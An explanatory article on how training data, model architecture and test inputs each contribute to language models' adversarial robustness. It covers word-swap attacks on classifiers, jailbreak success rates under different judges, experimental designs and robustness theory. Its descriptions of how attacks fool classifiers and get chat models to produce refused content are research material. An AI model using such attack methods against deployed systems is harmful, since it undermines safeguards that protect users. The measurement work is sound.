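# How much training data, model architecture and inference inputs each contribute to the adversarial robustness of language models

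## What the robustness of a fine-tuned model depends on

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words. Developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as sorting film reviews into good and bad, flagging hate speech or answering questions in a chat window. The model's adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving correct or permitted outputs when someone deliberately alters the input to make it fail. This robustness depends on the original model, the fine-tuning data and the inputs an attacker can alter. Researchers have often measured the combined effect of these factors but have rarely measured how much each contributes.

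### Pretraining and fine-tuning

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out the recipe that many text classifiers still follow. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learned from 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, using two tasks that need no human labels. In the first task, the training program picked 15% of the tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model splits text), hid most of them, and adjusted the network's parameters to predict the picked tokens better. In the second, the network learned to tell whether one passage followed another in the source.

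Fine-tuning starts from the parameters that pretraining produced. To fine-tune BERT, Devlin and colleagues added a small output layer for each task and trained the whole network further on labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative. This took at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors, so one pretrained model could be the starting point for many fine-tuned ones, each with its own dataset. Chat models are far larger and write text instead of choosing labels, but they too are pretrained on general text and then trained further on conversations, including requests that the model should refuse. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) describes BERT's descendants as the backbone of classification and retrieval work, and they also serve as filters around chat models.

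### A film review with three words changed

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give the example of a review that reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Their program, TextFooler, replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". Any reader would see both versions as negative, but the classifier, a small recurrent network, gave them opposite labels.

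This is a text-edit attack: it swaps words or characters while trying to keep the meaning. Jin and colleagues state the two conditions formally. If F is the classifier, X the original text and X′ the altered one, then X′ counts as an adversarial example when

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a score for how close the two texts are in meaning and ε is the lowest score the experimenter accepts. The second condition stops the attacker from simply writing a different review. A computed score is an imperfect stand-in for a reader, though. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 film reviews before and after the attack, the labels agreed in 92% of cases, so a few of the attack's apparent successes may be texts whose meaning really did shift.

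### Measuring robustness

For a classifier, measurement is mostly counting. The experimenter takes N test texts, skips those the model already gets wrong, and attacks the rest. Each attack either changes the label or runs out of permitted edits. *SemRoDe* (2024), a study of defences against word swaps, gives the two standard rates:

- accuracy under attack = failed attacks / N
- attack success rate = successful attacks / (N − skipped texts)

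Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack works. Accuracy under attack equals the accuracy on unaltered text multiplied by (1 − ASR). In experiments by Jin and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, an ASR of about 87%.

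The attack success rate (ASR) counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that leaving out the other texts keeps differences in ordinary accuracy from being mistaken for differences in robustness. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, by Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), the choice of measure changes the conclusion. They fine-tuned GPT-2-medium, an early OpenAI model, to detect gender bias, first directly and then with an extra round of training on related data. The extra round raised accuracy from 74.3% to 80.6%, but it also raised the ASR from 45.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy under attack still rose slightly, from 40.8% to 41.0%, because the model classified more texts correctly before the attack. A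 developer who looked only at accuracy under attack would have missed that the model had become easier to fool.

Chat models need a different procedure, since a free-form reply has no stored label to compare it with. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chat model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, divide the measurement into a set of base prompts that ask for forbidden content, a transformation that rewrites each prompt, and a judge. The judge is a person or a program that marks each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks marked as successes. The ASR depends heavily on the judge, which is one reason why rates from different studies are hard to compare. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking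 Jailbreaks*, recorded ASRs of 96.0% and 2.7% for the same type of attack under two judges.

Because some models give unsafe replies even to plain requests, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on the same 264 base prompts, both unaltered and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. A panel of language models, calibrated against human raters, judged the replies. The paper defines the resilience gap as the share of acceptable replies without an attack minus the share under attack. On average, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was negative for three of the eight models, meaning that they gave a larger share of acceptable replies under attack. This could reflect real robustness, but Maple and colleagues note that a model may also have failed to understand the rewritten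 prompt, or refused it because it looked like a jailbreak.

### Robustness as a function

Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, who try to predict robustness from the fine-tuning data, offer a compact notation for what such experiments measure:

$$R(f, D, D^*) = \frac{1}{|D^*|}\sum_{x \in D^*} d\big(f_D(x),\, f_D(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f is the pretrained model, D is the fine-tuning dataset, and f_D is the classifier produced by fine-tuning f on D. D* is the set of test inputs, which must not overlap with D, and |D*| is the number of inputs in it. Each x is one test input, and x + δ is the same text after the attacker's edit (the plus sign comes from work on images, where an attacker adds numbers to pixel values). The function d compares the classifier's outputs on x and x + δ. If d is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails,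 and D* holds only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, R is the attack success rate. A high R then means a less robust model, the opposite of what the word "robustness" suggests.

The formula leaves two things implicit. One is the attack, which is contained in δ. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested three word-swapping programs on the same BERT classifier, fine-tuned on one collection of news stories, and the programs succeeded 79.6%, 75.0% and 71.0% of the time. The attack also includes the attacker's budget, and looser limits would have raised these rates. Li and colleagues let an attacker change at most 30% of the words in news stories and 10% in the much longer film reviews in their second dataset. They also limited the number of synonyms per word and of queries to the model.

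The other factor is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of the new output layer. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the same model on the same data with five seeds. On a small dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. On a far larger dataset of paired questions, the standard deviation was 0.07 points. Zhou and colleagues ran no attacks, but attack success rates on the first task would probably be no steadier than accuracy. Two runs agreed on only 72% of answers on that task, so the set of inputs that count towards the attack success rate would also change from run to run.

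A fuller notation is therefore R(f, D, D*; A, s), where A is the attack and s is the seed. For chat models, the judge is another argument. A difference between two measured values of R is evidence about the effect of one argument only if the experimenter has held the others fixed, or at least knows how much they affect R.

### Changing the model or changing the data

Most studies of robustness take what Dang and colleagues call a model-first approach. Researchers alter the model, for instance by replacing its attention layers or adding noise to its internal word representations, then fine-tune each version on the same dataset, attack it and compare the results. They measure R(f₁, D, D*) − R(f₂, D, D*). This approach assumes that vulnerability comes mainly from the model, and it cannot show what the dataset contributes because the dataset never changes. In a data-first study, researchers keep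 the model f fixed and change the training dataset, measuring R(f, D₁, D*) − R(f, D₂, D*).

Jin and colleagues trained three networks on each of five classification datasets, so their results show how the attack success rate (ASR) varies with both model and data. On short film reviews, the ASR calculated from their accuracies is about 96% for both a convolutional and a recurrent network, and 87% for BERT. For BERT, the ASR ranges from about 80% on fake-news detection to 93% on Yelp reviews. The spread is roughly 10 points across models and 13 across datasets, but these similar figures don't establish that model and data contribute equally.

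The question isn't settled, and on the data side the difficulty is with the test inputs, D*. Dang and colleagues assume that these come from the same source as the fine-tuning data and are numerous enough that the particular sample hardly matters, so they shorten R(f, D, D*) to R(f, D). This works well when every dataset is sampled from one collection. But when a study switches from Yelp reviews to fake news, the test inputs change along with the fine-tuning data. The texts that Jin and colleagues attacked averaged 152 words for Yelp and 885 for fake news, and the tasks also differed. Some of the 13-point difference may therefore have nothing to do with what BERT learned from either dataset.

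Commercial comparisons are even harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the improvement to new training techniques. The two figures alone are not enough to separate the effect of those techniques from that of a different starting model, although the tests may well be identical for both models.

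### Architecture and pretrained model

On the model side, the 10 points could come from BERT's architecture, its pretraining or both. BERT has a different architecture from the two older networks, but it was also pretrained on more than three billion words before it was trained on the film reviews, while the other two started with only pretrained word vectors.

Strictly speaking, architecture means only the types, number and width of a network's layers. BERT-base has 12 layers of width 768 and about 110 million parameters, and BERT-large has 24 layers of width 1,024 and about 340 million. A pretrained model combines an architecture with everything else that shaped it before fine-tuning, including the pretraining text, the training objective (the task used to train the network) and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens. The symbol f stands for this whole combination. In papers on robustness,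 comparisons of "architecture" are often comparisons of these whole combinations.

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept the architecture of BERT-large but changed the pretraining. It used up to 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, trained on much larger batches, chose a new set of words to hide each time the model saw a passage, dropped the task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive, and replaced the tokenizer. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-large scored 86.6%. The new procedure reached 89.0% on about the same amount of text, and 90.2% with more text and longer training. None of this gain came from the architecture. So when a study finds that RoBERTa resists an attack better than BERT, it has found an effect of pretraining, even if it labels the result as an effect of architecture. Comparing BERT-base with BERT-large comes closer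 to isolating architecture, because both were trained on the same text.

Separating the effect of architecture from that of pretraining in a controlled experiment is expensive, because it requires pretraining models again. Antoun and colleagues did this for ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3, two newer descendants of BERT. ModernBERT's developers had reported better scores than DeBERTaV3's but had not disclosed the details of their training data. Antoun and colleagues pretrained a French ModernBERT on the same text as an existing French DeBERTaV3, with the same tokenizer. ModernBERT then scored lower on every task, though it trained much faster. The two models still differed in training objective, and the comparison measured accuracy on ordinary text rather than under attack, but it shows that a ranking attributed to architecture can reverse once the pretraining data match.

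The claim that the fine-tuning dataset matters as much as the architecture can therefore mean two things. In the weaker version, "architecture" means the whole pretrained model, and ordinary experiments with downloaded models can test the claim. In the strict version, it means only the layout, and a test needs models that share their pretraining. Either test must measure how much R changes when only D changes and how much it changes when only the model changes, under the same attack and on the same test inputs. Both changes must be clearly larger than the variation between seeds. The claim must also specify how widely each factor varies. Removing a tenth of a dataset is a smaller change than replacing all of it, just as adding layers to BERT is a smaller change than replacing it with a recurrent network, so a researcher could make either factor look dominant by varying it widely and the other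 narrowly.

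## Experimental designs that can separate the factors

To compare the effects of the fine-tuning dataset and the architecture, an experimenter has to vary both in the same experiment. The standard way is a crossed design, which tests every combination of the chosen settings. Two pretrained models, two fine-tuning datasets and two sets of test inputs give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The experimenter fine-tunes each model on each dataset to produce four classifiers, then runs the same attack with the same limits on each classifier, once per set of inputs.

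### A worked example

Take two invented models, M and N, and two datasets, A and B. Inputs a come from the same source as A, and inputs b from the same source as B. The attack success rates are:

| Model | Fine-tuning dataset | Inputs a | Inputs b |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | A | 60% | 40% |
| M | B | 50% | 30% |
| N | A | 56% | 36% |
| N | B | 46% | 18% |

A factor's main effect is the average change in the result when that factor changes, taken over all settings of the others. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a textbook chapter, writes it as a difference between two averages. For the training data this is

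ME(data) = ȳ(A) − ȳ(B) = (60 + 40 + 56 + 36)/4 − (50 + 30 + 46 + 18)/4 = 48 − 36 = 12 points.

The same calculation gives a difference of 53 − 31 = 22 points for the inputs and 45 − 39 = 6 points for the model. Each of the three comparisons uses all eight rates, so one crossed experiment replaces three separate ones.

Each main effect is also the average of four comparisons in which only that factor changes. Going from N to M raises the success rate by 4 points in three of these comparisons and by 12 in the fourth. The four differences are 10, 10, 10 and 18 points for the data, and 20, 20, 20 and 28 points for the inputs. For each factor, the largest difference involves N fine-tuned on B and attacked on inputs b. This combination has a success rate of 18%, whereas the pattern in the other seven rates would predict 26%.

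This is an interaction, meaning that one factor's effect depends on the setting of another. The textbook measures it as half the difference between two conditional effects:

INT(data, model) = ½ [ME(data | N) − ME(data | M)] = ½ (14 − 10) = 2 points,

where ME(data | N) is the effect of the data when the model is N. The data–inputs and model–inputs interactions are also 2 points. So is the three-way interaction, which is half the difference between the data–model interaction on inputs b (4 points) and on inputs a (0).

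To express these effects as shares, the experimenter adds up the squared distances of the eight rates from their mean of 42, which gives a total sum of squares of 1,360. *SafetyRepro* (2026), which divides the variation in alignment test scores between the model and details of the test such as the prompt template, uses the usual definition of a factor's share:

η²(X) = SS(X) / SS(total).

With two settings per factor and eight rates, SS(X) is 8 × (effect/2)². That is 288 for the data, 968 for the inputs, 72 for the model and 8 for each of the four interactions. The shares are about 21% for training data, 71% for inputs, 5% for the model and 2% for all the interactions combined. The data's effect is twice the model's in points, but squaring makes it four times the model's as a share of variance. A claim that one factor matters "twice as much" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is given.

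### When training and test texts change together

Most studies of classifiers test each classifier only on held-out texts from its own training corpus. This gives only four of the eight rates in the table, 60% and 56% for dataset A and 30% and 18% for dataset B. The averages are 58% and 24%, so such a study reports a 34-point effect of training data.

Of the 34-point difference in this example, 12 points come from the training data and 22 from the inputs. The inputs are a confound because they changed along with the training data and could produce the same difference. If the experimenter computes variance shares from these four rates, training data receives 94% instead of 21%. More test texts or training runs would make the 34-point estimate more precise but wouldn't separate the two effects. That estimate may be enough for a developer who wants to know how a film-review classifier and a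 news classifier will each perform in use, but it doesn't show whether different training data would help.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, faced the same problem in a study without attacks. They searched the internal representations of four language models for a signal that separates correct from faulty programs, fitting it on example programs and testing it on two benchmarks. When the fitting examples came from the benchmark itself, benchmark and fitting source "change together and cannot be told apart". They therefore left the fitting source out of their pooled analysis and measured its effect on each benchmark separately.

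### Crossing corpora requires matching labels

Few classifier studies cross training and test corpora because the two corpora need the same set of labels with the same meaning. A classifier trained to sort news into topics has no output for "positive review", so nobody can score it on Yelp. Amazon polarity and Yelp polarity, two of the nine corpora in the study by Dang and colleagues, meet this requirement, since both divide customer reviews into positive and negative. An experimenter could fine-tune BERT and RoBERTa on equal-sized samples of each and attack all four classifiers on both sets of reviews. The data–inputs interaction would show whether a classifier is easier or harder to fool on texts from its own training source, which the matched design can't reveal.

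One remaining limitation is that Amazon and Yelp reviews are fairly similar, so a small effect of training data in this experiment would be little evidence of how much the difference between reviews and news matters. Another is that the attack success rate counts only texts that a classifier first got right, so it would be measured on a somewhat different set for each of the four classifiers. Attacking only the reviews that all four classify correctly removes that difference but leaves out the harder reviews.

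Chat models are easier to cross with inputs because any of them can receive any prompt. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 small models on the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts, so differences in the models' results can't come from differences in the prompts.

### Variance shares depend on the chosen settings

Suppose the experimenter replaces model M with an older network that is 20 points easier to attack in every combination. Its rates are 80% and 60% after training on A, and 70% and 50% after training on B. The main effect of the training data is still 12 points, but the model effect rises from 6 points to 26. The model's share of variance rises from 5% to 51%, and the data's share falls from 21% to 11%. The data's share shrank, even though the datasets are the same, because the experimenter chose two models that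 differ more in robustness.

There is an old dispute in genetics over using the same arithmetic to divide human traits between genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) argued that the division doesn't measure what people think it does. If two people lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't show who contributed more to the wall. Analysis of variance avoids this difficulty by dividing up deviations from an average instead of the trait itself. The result then depends on which genes and environments are in the population, which is why Lewontin called it a "local analysis".

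Using a single model can increase the variance of the results, even though it removes the model's share. In the invented example, the variance of all eight rates is 1,360/8 = 170. It falls to 125 with model M alone but rises to 197 with model N alone, because N responds more strongly to changes of data and inputs.

Lewontin allowed one exception, where effects add up without interactions. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so an analysis of one population can be informative about others. Even then, only the difference in points carries over, as the 12 points did when the older network replaced M, and not the share of variance. Lewontin wanted to replace shares with the "norm of reaction", a table giving the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. He thought it nearly impossible to obtain for complex human traits, since nobody can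 raise the same genotype in many environments. Machine learning researchers can fine-tune the same pretrained model as often as they like, and a full table of attack success rates is a norm of reaction for the settings they tried. Lewontin's advice to give up on variance shares altogether therefore seems too strong for a designed experiment, provided that the full table appears beside them.

In the results Ribeiro and colleagues report, the factors rank differently on two benchmarks, even though the models and methods were the same. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that use software libraries, the source of the fitting data accounted for 75% of the variance in accuracy, the method of extracting the signal for 16% and the model for 9%. On HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems, the figures were 18%, 42% and 40%. The ranking probably changed mainly because the worst data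 source lowered average accuracy by 30 points on BigCodeBench and only 8 on HumanEval.

Ribeiro and colleagues also compared reading the signal at the last token of a program with averaging it over the whole program. Pooled over both benchmarks, this choice had a main effect of under 1%, but its interaction with the benchmark was 12%, because averaging worked better on one benchmark and the last token worked better on the other. In a robustness study, a factor with a small main effect could likewise have larger effects that cancel across benchmarks.

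A claim that one factor matters "as much as" another has meaning only relative to a stated list of corpora and pretrained models, and the comparison is best made in points. The lists also need a justification. One reasonable choice is the models and datasets that a developer with a given task would consider.

### Chance differences between training runs

Unlike the invented rates, real ones vary with the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning runs repeated with five seeds on the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers, ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A study with one run per dataset could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the data.

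Repeating every combination with several seeds lets the experimenter estimate the noise, which is impossible with a single run of each. For a design with k two-setting factors and m independent repeats of each combination, the textbook gives the variance of an effect as 4σ²/(m·2ᵏ), where σ is the standard deviation between repeats. The eight rates in the worked example are not all independent, because they come from only four trained classifiers and a lucky training run would lower the success rate on both sets of inputs. For the effects of data and model, k is therefore 2 and the standard error is σ/√m. If σ were 4 points, a single run per classifier would give a standard error of 4 points, and the model effect of 6 points could well be due to chance. Five seeds would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points.

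Noise also distorts variance shares, because even a factor with no effect will produce some difference by chance. *SafetyRepro* therefore also reports a corrected share, ω², which subtracts the average contribution of chance.

Chang and colleagues measured how much chance in training affects jailbreaking. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data recipes (different sources, filters and mixtures of text), then ran the same safety training on each model with two different seeds, which produced 150 models with the same architecture. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. The interval around the recipe's share is wide, from 12% to 70%, but the best estimate is that chance in training mattered about as much as the choice of recipe.

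Studies that train one model per dataset can therefore rank the datasets incorrectly. The average failure rates of the 25 recipes had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and estimating a recipe's average from a single model had a standard error of 3.44 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model each, the order differed from that of the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. Three pretraining runs per recipe reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

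Using the same seed for every run doesn't eliminate chance variation, at least in runs as long as those Chang and colleagues studied. They repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with the same starting parameters and order of examples, but small differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations still made the runs diverge. The models' failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for models built on the same pretraining run. Experimenters can average over this variation instead.

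### The multi-bootstrap

Most robustness studies fine-tune a single downloaded copy of BERT. Their results concern that particular copy, even when they use many fine-tuning seeds. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the artifact (one set of trained parameters) from the procedure that produced it (architecture, training data and training method). So that researchers could draw conclusions about the procedure, they pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds and released all the models. Each run took four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips.

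They also proposed a way to calculate uncertainty when both the seeds and the test texts are samples from something larger. An ordinary bootstrap estimates the error of an average by drawing new samples from the data at hand, with replacement, and watching how much the average moves. The multi-bootstrap does this for seeds and test examples together:

1. From the n_s available pretraining seeds, draw n_s seeds with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
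2. Separately draw n_x test examples with replacement from the n_x available.
3. Compute the average score over the drawn seeds and examples,

$$\hat\theta^* = \frac{1}{n_s n_x}\sum_{j,\,i}\ell_{ji},$$

where ℓ_ji is the score of the j-th drawn model on the i-th drawn example.

4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times. The spread of the results estimates the error of the original average.

If each pretraining seed has several fine-tuning runs, the method averages over them within each draw. To test whether a change improves the score, the experimenter subtracts the unchanged version's score from the changed version's in every draw. The p-value is the fraction of draws in which this difference is negative.

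For accuracy under attack, ℓ_ji is 1 if the classifier still gives the right label after the attack and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is harder to express this way because its denominator varies from model to model. Sellam and colleagues prove their result for simple averages and conjecture that it holds more widely.

With equal numbers of runs, this method will usually measure the effect of data more precisely than the effect of architecture. An experimenter can fine-tune the same 25 checkpoints on dataset A and on dataset B, using the same drawn seeds for both. In this paired comparison, a checkpoint that happens to be fragile is fragile with both datasets, so much of its influence cancels. Two architectures can't share a checkpoint, so the experimenter has to draw their seeds independently, and nothing cancels. A study could therefore find a statistically significant effect of data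 and none of architecture even if the two effects were equally large.

Sellam and colleagues tried the method on gender bias, measured as the correlation between a model's handling of pronouns for 60 occupations and the real share of women in them. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across plain BERT models pretrained with different seeds. They then used pronoun-swapped text either to continue training existing models or to pretrain new ones from scratch. Pretraining from scratch led to a lower average correlation, 0.192 against 0.256. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations. It rose to 0.132 when they resampled both, which is weak evidence of any difference. Many robustness studies attack only one or two models on a few hundred texts, so their results are also uncertain because of both the training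 seeds and the choice of texts.

### Many samples from one corpus

A study can use many seeds and test texts but still include too few datasets to support general conclusions. For example, a researcher might draw a hundred training sets from Yelp and a hundred from a news corpus, fine-tune a model on each, and run a statistical test on the 200 attack success rates. The test would probably find a highly significant difference between Yelp and that news corpus, but the result couldn't be generalized to reviews and news because the study includes only one dataset of each type.

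Hurlbert (1984) named this mistake pseudoreplication, or false replication, in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. In one of Hurlbert's examples, an experimenter studying how maple leaves decay in a lake puts eight bags of leaves at one spot one metre deep and eight at another spot ten metres deep, and finds a significant difference after a month. The difference between the two spots is real, but it may not be due to depth, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert found this error in 27% of 176 published field experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

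A formula shows why more samples don't help. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of attack success rates between corpora, and σ_w the standard deviation between samples within one corpus. With C corpora and n samples from each, the variance of the overall average is

σ_c²/C + σ_w²/(C·n).

Increasing n shrinks only the second term. If σ_c were 10 points and σ_w 3, nine corpora with one sample each would give a standard error of about 3.5 points. A hundred samples from each would lower it to 3.3. Treating the 900 samples as independent datasets would give about 0.35, roughly a tenth of the true value.

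Drawing many samples from one corpus, such as Yelp, can still show how robustness varies within it with properties like average text length. But support for a claim about datasets in general depends on the number of corpora. Similarly, support for a claim about models in general depends on the number of pretrained models, and ten fine-tuned copies of BERT and ten of RoBERTa count as two.

### Changing the data on purpose

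Even across many independent corpora, a correlation between a data property and robustness does not show what causes the robustness. Corpora with long texts may also have fewer labels, richer vocabulary and cleaner annotation, any of which could explain why their classifiers are harder to attack. Hurlbert distinguishes experiments that only measure existing differences from those in which the experimenter gives different treatments to different units and could assign them at random. Comparing oaks and maples where they already grow in a forest is the first kind, and any difference between them could come from the soil. Placing oak and maple leaves at randomly chosen spots in a lake is the second kind, because the experimenter assigns the locations even though the species are fixed.

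Fine-tuning makes it easy to run experiments that vary only the training data. A researcher can start from one corpus, decide at random which texts to include in each training set, keep the model and the test inputs fixed, and compare the resulting attack success rates. If chance alone decides whether a group of texts is included, its presence has no systematic link to the seed, the model or the rest of the data. The researcher can then test whether the model would have been more robust without those texts, which correlation alone can't establish. The comparison also needs a control for dataset size. For example, a researcher who removes the thousand shortest reviews should remove a thousand random reviews from another copy of the dataset and compare the two results.

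An intervention can change more than the factor being studied. When Sellam and colleagues continued BERT's training on pronoun-swapped text, the average bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261. They compared each model with its own earlier version, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). But the treated models had also trained for 50,000 more steps, so this comparison alone doesn't separate the effect of the new text from that of the extra training.

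Interventions can also show that a plausible explanation is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that their signal for correct code was unreliable because the correct and faulty programs in each pair used to fit it also differed in style, variable names and structure. So they built new pairs by inserting a single fault into a correct program and changing nothing else. The signal fitted to these pairs separated held-out pairs of the same kind 83.3% of the time on BigCodeBench. But it picked the correct program out of four independently written candidates only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the signal fitted to the original pairs and 25% for guessing.

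## Theory: limits that the data set for every model

A theorem can cover every possible classifier, while an experiment covers only the models and datasets it tests. If even the best classifier for some kind of data must fail under attack, a better architecture can't help. Nearly all such results concern images. An image is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour, and the attacker changes these numbers slightly. Researchers measure the size of a change by the largest change to any one number (the ℓ∞ distance), by straight-line distance (ℓ2) or by the count of changed numbers (ℓ0). A classifier's robust error is the probability that some change within a limit ε leads to a wrong label, which equals 1 minus its accuracy under the strongest possible attack within that limit.

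### The same task in different pixels

Applying a reversible transformation to a set of images doesn't change the best possible accuracy on images that haven't been adversarially altered, because a classifier can undo the transformation before choosing a label. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that such a transformation can completely change robustness.

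In their example, the images are spread evenly over all combinations of n pixel values, and the label depends on whether the first pixel is above ½. An attacker who may shift every pixel by up to ε can flip only the images whose first pixel lies within ε of ½, so the robust error is 2ε. A transformation then rearranges the images so that the label depends on whether the sum of all pixels exceeds n/2. The attacker can now shift every pixel in the same direction and move the sum by nε. Sums of n independent pixel values mostly fall within about √n of n/2, so when n is large the attacker can push nearly any image across the boundary. The robust error is at least

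1 − 1/(4nε²).

CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image, and a common attack limit is ε = 8/255. With these values, the robust error is about 6% before the transformation and at least 91% after it. The bound applies to the perfectly accurate classifier; a classifier that always gave the same label would be immune to attack but wrong half the time.

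Ding and colleagues then tried milder transformations on real images, which left the pictures recognisable to people. They smoothed the handwritten digits of MNIST, which turns sharp black-and-white edges grey, and raised or lowered the contrast of CIFAR-10. For each version, they trained one network in the ordinary way and another by adversarial training, which uses attacked versions of the training images.

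| Images | Accuracy without attack (ordinary training) | Accuracy under attack (adversarial training) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pure black and white | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, lower contrast | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, much higher contrast | 92.9% | 79.4% |

Ordinary accuracy varies by at most about 2 points within each collection, while accuracy under attack varies by 15 points on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10. The architecture and the attack stayed the same within each collection, but Ding and colleagues tested each network on the version of the data it had trained on, so the training and test images changed together.

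Models can be more robust on a harder task. On small photographs of clothing, ordinary accuracy was 92.7% and accuracy under attack was 65.3%. When Ding and colleagues reduced the photographs to outlines, ordinary accuracy fell to 88.3% but accuracy under attack rose to 86.6%.

They could not find the property of the images that explains these differences. High contrast puts pixel values close to 0 or 1, which leaves the attacker less room, but allowing attacks to go outside this range barely changed the CIFAR-10 results. High contrast also moves the classes further apart. But when they shrank the black-and-white digits until the classes were as close together as in a smoothed version, the network resisted 98.6% of attacks, compared with 91.3% for the smoothed digits.

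### When a robust classifier can exist

Several proofs that robustness is impossible rely on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces by which any region that fills a fair share of the space lies close to almost every point in it. Ding and colleagues give an example with ten equally large classes and images spread evenly over the space. If a classifier is perfectly accurate, nine of the classes fill 90% of the space, and more than 99.4% of the space is in those classes or within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of them. The tenth class fills 10% of the space, but less than 0.6% of the space is beyond the attacker's reach, so an attack can succeed on at least 94% of that class's images.

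But Ding and colleagues also trained a network on black-and-white MNIST and proved that its robust error on the test images was at most 3%. Both results are correct, because real digits are not spread evenly. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), one well-known impossibility proof shows that the probability of an adversarial example approaches 1 as the number of dimensions increases, provided that the density of the data stays bounded. The proof doesn't apply if the images are concentrated in a tiny part of the space.

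Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that such crowding is necessary for robustness. They call a class concentrated if some set S contains at least a share 1 − η of its images but has a volume of at most C·e^(−nε), where C is a constant. If any classifier has a robust error of at most η against ℓ2 changes of size ε, then at least one class must be concentrated. The proof has three steps:

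1. For at least one class, the classifier's robust error is at most η. Let S be the set of points that receive this class's label and keep it under every permitted change. S contains at least 1 − η of the class.
2. Every point in S lies at least ε inside the region with that label. S therefore fits into what remains of the region after removing a layer of thickness ε.
3. In many dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies near its surface. Removing a tenth of a ball's radius leaves 0.9ⁿ of its volume, which for n = 3,072 is about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. A theorem of geometry, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, gives a similar limit for other shapes.

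Concentration alone doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. If at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions, some classifier has a robust error of at most η + γ. It assigns each class's label to everything within ε of that class's region, after removing any overlaps.

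This proof shows that the classifier exists but gives no general method for finding it. The concentration the proof requires can also be trivial. If 95% of the pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust. Still, natural images clearly occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, since random pixels look like static, and people recognise natural images despite small changes. The distribution of natural images therefore doesn't seem to rule out robust classifiers, and the failures of trained networks need another explanation.

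### Robust and non-robust features

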